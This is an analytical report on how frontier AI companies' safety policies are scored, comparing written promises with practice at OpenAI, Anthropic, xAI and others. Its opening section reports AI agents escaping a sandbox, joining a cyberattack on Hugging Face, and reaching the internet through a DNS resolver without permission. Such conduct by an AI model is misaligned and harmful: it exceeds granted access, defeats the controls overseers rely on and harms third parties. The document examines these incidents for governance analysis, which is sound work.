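OpenAI's policy has an exception for rivals' behaviour, but the company twice stopped some of its own work in 2026. The first pause followed an incident in July, when thousands of OpenAI's AI agents broke out of a sandbox (the closed environment where it tests unreleased models) and hundreds of them joined a cyberattack on the AI company Hugging Face.

OpenAI responded by pausing reinforcement learning, a form of training that uses rewards, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. The pause began in late July, according to Kahn's *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* (2026). OpenAI announced it on 18 August in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), and its largest planned training run was still on hold then.

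On 20 September, despite the new security measures, an agent without permission to use the internet found a way to send questions to a public chatbot through a DNS resolver, a service that translates web addresses into the numbers computers use. OpenAI then stopped running its most capable models altogether. This second pause covered both training and evaluation and lasted until 1 October, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November. OpenAI now trains its frontier models without live internet access.

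The first pause went further than OpenAI's policy required. The policy requires safeguards during development once a model reaches the Critical level, but the pause began before OpenAI concluded, on 7 August, that its upcoming model Astra might have reached that level for cyberattacks. The second pause is closer to what the policy requires, because OpenAI had by then confirmed the Critical rating in *Path to Astra*. A sandbox escape is also good evidence that the safeguards during development were inadequate.

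OpenAI wrote of "great cost and delays to frontier research" from these pauses, and it estimated that its new monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the models it monitored. Companies don't usually accept such delays and expense for appearance's sake, although OpenAI also had its reputation to repair after the attack.

OpenAI attributed its decision to the Hugging Face incident and the early evidence about Astra, and didn't mention any rating. Pressure from its staff may also have contributed. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) lists several recent departures, including that of the head of safety systems. It also quotes Andrew Freedman of the non-profit Fathom, who argued that more researchers would have left without a pause.

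Anthropic, which had published the first pause commitment, saw no need to pause that August. Days before OpenAI's announcement, it said that its most capable models wouldn't need a pause if the company followed the safeguards in its 186-page report. Anthropic's models had also gained unauthorised access to other systems during testing, after accidentally receiving internet access, though they hadn't broken out of a sandbox. OpenAI's decision to stop some of its training doesn't prove that it was the more careful of the two, since its incident was worse, but the contrast does show how poorly the wording of a policy can predict a pause.

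OpenAI's pauses are still a weak substitute for a firm promise, because the company alone decided when to stop, how much to stop and when to restart, and it could decide differently next time. But its policy may come to match its practice. OpenAI is rewriting the Preparedness Framework, and it argued in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run.

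The pauses are also relevant to Anthropic's argument that a company can't stop alone and stay competitive. OpenAI stopped twice within three months and is still one of the leading developers, so a company can stay competitive after a pause of a week or two, though it might not after a pause of a year. OpenAI now makes a similar argument to Anthropic's. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that on 30 November OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, called for AI companies to agree on shared limits and to have safeguards ready before each further step. According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), an AI-assisted summary of their post, OpenAI said that its pause put it at a competitive disadvantage and that a developer holding back alone can lose ground. OpenAI has not yet specified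 the first threshold or how a company would pass it.

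## Do the scores reward wording or safer practice?

In 2026 OpenAI stopped some of its training before its policy required it to, and Anthropic got a better grade for its policy in the year it dropped its promise to pause. So a company's score may be a poor guide to how it behaves. SaferAI's scores are the easiest to examine because it publishes its weights and reasons, and because other researchers have studied the same policies and some of the same companies' conduct.

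### Complete policies with low scores

The table sets the number of common elements that METR found in each policy in December 2025 beside SaferAI's score for the company.

| Company | Common elements (of 9) | SaferAI score |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 9 | 34% |
| OpenAI | 9 | 33% |
| G42 | 9 | 24% |
| Meta | 9 | 21% |
| Google DeepMind | 9 | 20% |
| Microsoft | 9 | 18% |
| Amazon | 8 | 18% |
| Magic | 7 | 11% |
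| xAI | 6 | 16% |
| NVIDIA | 5 | 16% |
| Naver | 5 | 10% |
| Cohere | 4 | 8% |

A rank correlation measures how closely two lists agree on the order of the same companies. It is 1 if the orders match exactly and around 0 if they are unrelated. Here it is about 0.89, so companies with more of the common elements usually have higher scores.

Having all nine doesn't secure a high score, though. Anthropic's score is almost twice Microsoft's, and Amazon matched Microsoft with one element fewer.

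Twelve companies are too few for a precise estimate, and much of the correlation comes from the gap between the six with complete policies and the other six. Among those other six, the correlation falls to 0.75.

METR and SaferAI also look for many of the same things, including thresholds, security and conditions for pausing. The correlation between METR's count and SaferAI's scores for risk treatment, which covers safeguards and testing, is about 0.80. For governance it is only about 0.50, probably because METR's two governance elements, accountability and updating, appear in all twelve policies and so can't distinguish between the companies. Much of the 0.89 correlation therefore comes from two organisations checking the same documents for similar content, and neither organisation measured whether anyone was safer.

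### What Google DeepMind could gain from a rewrite

The average of Google DeepMind's four dimension scores is (22 + 21 + 27 + 12) / 4 = 20.5, which SaferAI reports as 20%. If its governance score rose from 12% to 75%, the highest among its peers, its total would be (22 + 21 + 27 + 75) / 4 = 36.25, or 36%. Anthropic leads with 34%, and Google DeepMind would pass it with a governance score of 68%.

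The other dimensions offer much less.

| Dimension | Google DeepMind | Peer ceiling | Points added to the total by reaching the ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk identification | 22% | 47% | 6.3 |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | 21% | 39% | 4.5 |
| Risk treatment | 27% | 54% | 6.8 |
| Risk governance | 12% | 75% | 15.8 |

Nearly half of what Google DeepMind could gain by copying its peers is in governance. If it matched the best provisions on safeguards and monitoring instead, it would score only 27%.

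The rise to 36% requires no change in practice. SaferAI takes policies at face value, so Google DeepMind would get the points when it published the new text, before it had appointed a risk officer or hired an auditor. Some of the text might describe what the company already does. Its previous policy named three internal councils that the current one leaves out. Restoring the names would help readers and probably raise the score without changing what the company does.

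Stelling and colleagues write that their criteria measure whether a policy describes a process, not whether the process is any good. A company could score well for defining thresholds even if they are too high to catch a dangerous model before release, or for promising an audit even if it then chooses an auditor who lacks expertise or independence. To judge quality, the researchers would need internal documents and data on whether the safeguards work.

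A company with careful staff and a thin policy may score below one with careless staff and a thorough policy. An outsider who sees only the score can't tell which kind of company it belongs to.

### Promises from companies behind the frontier

Copying the best provisions might also mean copying promises that the companies that wrote them will rarely have to keep. On 16 of SaferAI's 65 criteria, the highest score belongs to a company outside the "frontier five" (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta), a group Stelling and colleagues chose for the capability of their models rather than their scores.

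Such companies are especially prominent in governance, where they are the sole leaders on eight of the twenty criteria. Microsoft leads on naming risk owners, internal audit and explaining its governance to outsiders. NVIDIA leads on emergency procedures, risk culture and having a central risk team, and G42 leads on its risk committee and external audits. Without these companies, the highest governance score Google DeepMind could reach by copying others would be lower than 75%.

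One explanation is that the frontier five have something to learn from the others. Microsoft, for example, already had an internal audit department that could start auditing AI. Another explanation is that companies behind the frontier risk less by making promises. If an auditor examines a model far from any danger threshold, the findings are unlikely to delay a launch worth billions of dollars.

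If the second explanation is right, companies with ambitious policies won't necessarily do more than others. Stelling and colleagues suggest that researchers compare the strength of companies' commitments with their documented practice. An earlier study of promises to the White House allows a rough version of that comparison.

### Promises to the White House and in Seoul

In 2023 and 2024, sixteen companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, such as protecting model weights and having people attack models to find their flaws. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, divided these commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators. They gave a company a point for each indicator where evidence it had published by the end of 2024 showed that it had done what it promised. Two of the researchers separately scored all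 480 company-indicator pairs and agreed on 76%, and the whole team discussed the rest.

On average, the companies met 53% of the indicators. OpenAI met the most, 83%, and Apple the fewest, 13%. The companies did worst on protecting model weights, with an average of 17% and eleven companies on zero. (The paper also gives this average as 22.9%, but that is too high to fit with eleven zeros and no company above two-thirds.)

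Companies could earn some points without doing much. Fourteen got full marks for watermarking, many because they made no audio or image models to watermark. All sixteen got a point for taking part in an information-sharing forum because they belonged to the same government-run consortium. Only OpenAI and Anthropic got the point for sharing information with the government, which they did through agreements that let the US AI Safety Institute test their models.

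A zero doesn't prove that a company broke its promise either. Public reporting was only one of the eight commitments, so a company could have kept several of the others without publishing anything about them. Wang and colleagues also can't tell whether companies did anything they wouldn't have done without the commitments.

Eight of the sixteen companies also appear in SaferAI's ratings, if we treat Google and Google DeepMind as the same company.

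| Company | White House indicators met | SaferAI score |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 83% | 33% |
| Anthropic | 80% | 34% |
| Google / Google DeepMind | 77% | 20% |
| Microsoft | 73% | 18% |
| Amazon | 67% | 18% |
| Meta | 67% | 21% |
| NVIDIA | 50% | 16% |
| Cohere | 43% | 8% |

The rank correlation between the two measures is about 0.86. This is some evidence against the most cynical view of the scores, that companies write good policies instead of doing the work. But both measures reward publishing, and a large company with many policy staff would do well on either. All six members of the Frontier Model Forum scored higher in the White House study than any of the other ten companies.

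The promise companies made in Seoul to publish a safety policy is easier to check. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) reports that eight of the twenty signatories, including all three Chinese ones, had not kept it. METR's index lists only six, because it puts IBM and Samsung in a separate group.

The Midas Project (2025) applied a stricter test and judged the first sixteen signatories on every part of their promise. In February 2025 it found that most had fallen short, including Meta, which had published its policy that month. The most demanding part of the promise is not to develop or deploy a model at all if its risks can't be kept below the company's thresholds. Outsiders have little chance of checking this part, because they would first need to know that a model had crossed a threshold.

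### Grok 4 and xAI's top mark for openness

xAI released its model Grok 4 in July 2025 without a model card, the document in which a developer normally reports a model's test results. Stelling and colleagues point out that xAI had committed in its policy to sharing such results. They also note that Grok 4 exceeded the limits for cyber capabilities in xAI's draft policy, and that xAI removed those limits from the version it published in August.

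xAI might reply that the draft covered only models it had not yet started to develop. Even so, SaferAI gave xAI 75% for reporting risks to the public, the joint highest score on that criterion. It based this on the August policy, which clearly sets out the risks it covers, and didn't count the missing model card because it scores only policies. On this criterion, at least, a company could get one of the best scores weeks after failing to do what the criterion is meant to encourage.

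### OpenAI and California's law

SB 53's fines make broken promises more costly. The available evidence on compliance in 2026 mostly concerns OpenAI and comes from the Midas Project's complaints.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex*, a safety report on a programming model, describes the first launch the company treated as High risk for cybersecurity. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model had reached that level, but could not rule it out. In February, Fortune (2026) reported that the Midas Project claimed this rating obliged OpenAI to add special safeguards against a model deceiving people or sabotaging safety research. The group said OpenAI did not appear to have added them before release. OpenAI replied that the group had misread its policy, but conceded that the wording was "ambiguous".

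The same safeguards came up again in July, after OpenAI's agents escaped from their sandbox. Fortune (2026) reported that some experts questioned whether OpenAI had properly put them in place for models it used on a large scale internally. SaferAI had given OpenAI 30% for measures against loss of control, the highest score of any company. One incident can't show that the ranking was wrong, since a company with weaker models might have had no agents capable of escaping, but ranking first on paper clearly didn't mean that OpenAI had the problem under control.

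The Midas Project's September complaint concerns a promise that is much easier to check. In May 2026, OpenAI published a separate Frontier Governance Framework to meet the law's requirements. In it, OpenAI promised to assess each new model for four kinds of risk (cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control) and to assign each risk a tier from one to three. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* that by September OpenAI had released GPT-5.6, an earlier preview of it and GPT-6 Astra, but had published no tiers for any of them. The Midas Project alleges at least three violations.

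OpenAI told Fortune it was "confident" that it complied with SB 53. It had tested GPT-5.6 and Astra under its older Preparedness Framework, so the missing tiers don't mean it skipped safety testing. But the Midas Project says that framework has no assessment for loss of control, the danger that had just materialised.

SaferAI scored the Preparedness Framework, whereas the complaint concerns the newer document. Anthropic also has a separate compliance framework, which SaferAI chose not to score. A company could therefore keep its most impressive promises in the document that raters read and put promises that are safer to make in the legally enforceable one. Raters could prevent this by scoring both documents and pointing out any promise that appears in only one.

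These are a watchdog's allegations, and a court might reject them. California has started to investigate OpenAI over a separate matter, the July attack on Hugging Face. The state's attorney general served the company with a subpoena at the end of September, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). The announcement says the investigation concerns incidents caused by OpenAI's operations and models, and also mentions monitoring the industry's compliance with California law. Pho's *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (2026) reports that SB 53 did not cover the attack. A company can therefore comply with a law about safety policies and still have a serious incident that the law doesn't cover.

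### The case for a standard structure

The missing tiers are also a good argument for making policies more alike. OpenAI had committed to four categories and three tiers, so anyone could see from its safety reports that the tiers were missing. Nobody could have made the same complaint if OpenAI had promised only to consider emerging risks as appropriate. If every developer used the same categories, readers would know where to look and could check all of them the same way.

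Regulators would benefit too. Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks*, argue that governments may have to judge safety policies whether regulation requires specific actions or only specifies how safe the results must be. Officials need practice at this, which is easier to get if the policies resemble one another. Public grades can also expose what the paper calls "safety washing", in which a company makes its policy sound better than it is.

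Clear wording also makes promises easier to enforce. Wang and colleagues initially disagreed on about a quarter of their scores, and vague language was one of the main reasons. They recommend that companies state the exact goal of each commitment and what evidence would show they had met it. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, told Forlini that companies are free to choose their own rules under SB 53, but "once you’ve set the rules, you have to follow through with it."

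That freedom weakens the case, however. OpenAI would have been less exposed to a complaint if it had never promised tiers, and other companies' lawyers have presumably noticed. A standard structure makes policies enforceable only if somebody also sets a minimum level of precision. California has not yet done so. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) lists the level of detail required in frameworks as one of the decisions the state faces as it puts the law into effect.

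Companies may also have good reasons to stay flexible. Stelling and colleagues distinguish two uses for a safety policy: helping a company learn to manage risks that nobody fully understands, and letting outsiders hold the company to its commitments. Vague language is tolerable for learning but a serious defect for accountability, and they find current policies better suited to learning. Since California and the EU now rely on these documents for accountability, that use should carry more weight, at least for commitments a company already knows how to keep.

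### What a standard structure could crowd out

Standardising policies too early could make it harder to discover better ones. Ziosi describes a dilemma for lawmakers, who may entrench ineffective policies if they act too soon and may leave people unprotected if they wait. SB 53 is meant to avoid this by letting companies design their own methods while the government checks the results. Raters could take away some of that freedom if they reward every company for including the same paragraphs.

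This matters less for governance than for risk analysis. Banks, airlines and nuclear plants have long used risk committees and internal auditors, so AI companies lose little by copying them. But nobody yet knows how to quantify the acceptable risk from an AI model, or how to show that safeguards keep the risk below that level. Stelling and colleagues suggest that companies score low on governance because they haven't adopted existing methods, and that they may score low on risk analysis because good methods are lacking. It would make sense to standardise governance now and leave risk analysis more open.

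The best policy might also look quite unlike any current one. Alaga and colleagues give the example of a company that trains no frontier models until it can formally verify that they are safe. Its policy would not need many of the common elements, such as filters for released models, and might score poorly on a checklist even though it kept risks lower.

Uniform commitments can also suit some companies badly. Wang and colleagues found that the White House had asked companies that mostly don't develop models to strengthen their protection of model weights. They recommend tailoring commitments to a company's role. A rater could do the same by giving companies such as Cohere a shorter list of criteria, though companies would then have an incentive to argue they belong in the easier group.

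Companies may also neglect whatever the lists leave out. In the first version of its policy, from 2023, OpenAI created a team effort to look for new categories of risk and admitted that its existing categories were "almost certainly not exhaustive". METR built its list from what the first three policies had in common, and the list didn't include this search for unknown risks. When SaferAI later scored the twelve policies, nine got zero for identifying unknown risks and none got more than 10%.

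That pattern fits the worry about neglect, but it doesn't show that METR's list caused it. OpenAI may have had its own reasons for dropping the commitment, and most of the other companies never had one. SaferAI does ask for such a process, so companies adding one after reading their scores would be a useful sign.

### Grading whether companies keep their word

Raters already grade some of what companies do. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) ranks OpenAI first in risk assessment because it runs a wider range of tests and works with outside testers, although Anthropic's policy gets a better grade than OpenAI's. A developer can't earn that lead by rewriting its policy. But the institute relies mostly on what companies disclose about their tests.

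Alaga and colleagues propose a rubric that also covers whether a company is likely to follow its policy. The rubric has seven criteria, each graded from A to F, and 21 indicators to help graders apply them.

| Criterion | What graders consider | Especially useful to have inside access? |
|---|---|---|
| Credibility | Whether the policy would keep risks acceptable if the company followed it | Yes |
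| Robustness | Whether it has safety margins and backup measures in case something fails | No |
| Feasibility | Whether the company has the skills and resources to do what it promises | Yes |
| Compliance | Whether staff have reasons to follow the policy and someone checks that they do | Yes |
| Empowerment | Whether those staff have enough time, money and independence | Yes |
| Transparency | Whether outsiders can understand the promises and the reasons for them | No |
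| External scrutiny | Whether outside experts review the policy and how the company carries it out | No |

Alaga and colleagues divide adherence into feasibility, compliance and empowerment. Graders would ask, for instance, whether the product team can interfere with the people who carry out the policy. That question directly addresses decoupling, in which a sound procedure has no influence on the work.

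The rubric also bases credibility on the evidence that a policy would work, however unusual the policy is. It contains no sample commitments, which Alaga and colleagues list as a limitation because companies may not know how to improve. However, the lack of samples also gives companies less to copy.

Alaga and colleagues advise against a single overall grade because a policy with an F for credibility and robustness would not deserve praise even if it had an A for everything else. They suggest that graders who still want one multiply the grades for the rubric's three categories instead of adding them, which makes it harder for a strong category to make up for a weak one.

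Multiplying SaferAI's four dimension scores and taking the fourth root would change the result of Google DeepMind's hypothetical rewrite. Anthropic would score 32%. Google DeepMind would still rise from 20% to 31% by improving governance alone, but it would no longer overtake Anthropic. A better formula reduces the gain from a lopsided rewrite, but it doesn't show whether the company has put the new policy into practice.

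Stelling and colleagues reviewed earlier work and found that the rubric had been proposed but not applied. Graders could use it in a survey, or in a Delphi study, where experts grade separately, discuss their reasons and then revise their grades. However, outside experts would have to guess at much of what the adherence criteria cover. An auditor could interview staff, read financial records and watch safety tests, but audits take more time and money and depend on the company's cooperation.

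What an audit can show depends on what the auditor is asked to examine. In its 2025 policy, Anthropic promised a yearly outside review of "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". Suppose a company promises to test each model for help with biological weapons and to add filters if the model crosses a threshold. An auditor reviewing procedure would check whether staff ran the test, recorded the result and added the filters if required. An auditor reviewing substance would also check whether the test was hard enough to game, whether the threshold was in the right place and how many harmful requests still got through.

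The procedural audit is still useful, since it would have quickly settled whether OpenAI had assigned its risk tiers without publishing them. But a company could pass it every year with filters that barely work. If raters gave full credit for external audits only when they covered both procedure and substance, developers would have less reason to buy the cheaper procedural audit. Illinois regulators will face the same choice when the state's audits begin in 2028.

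Another option is for outsiders to review risk reports, in which a developer sets out the evidence that a particular model is safe enough. METR's review of Anthropic's sabotage report is an early example. A developer gains little by copying a rival's report, because the evidence has to concern its own model. The reviewer can also disagree with the report's conclusion, which is more informative than noting that a policy has a section on the subject.

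A developer may still undermine such reviews by choosing a friendly reviewer or withholding the most important evidence. To reduce these problems, a regulator could choose the reviewer, and the reviewer could list the evidence it asked for and did not get. Raters could then score how far independent reviewers agreed with a developer's claims, and the developer could not improve that score by editing its policy.
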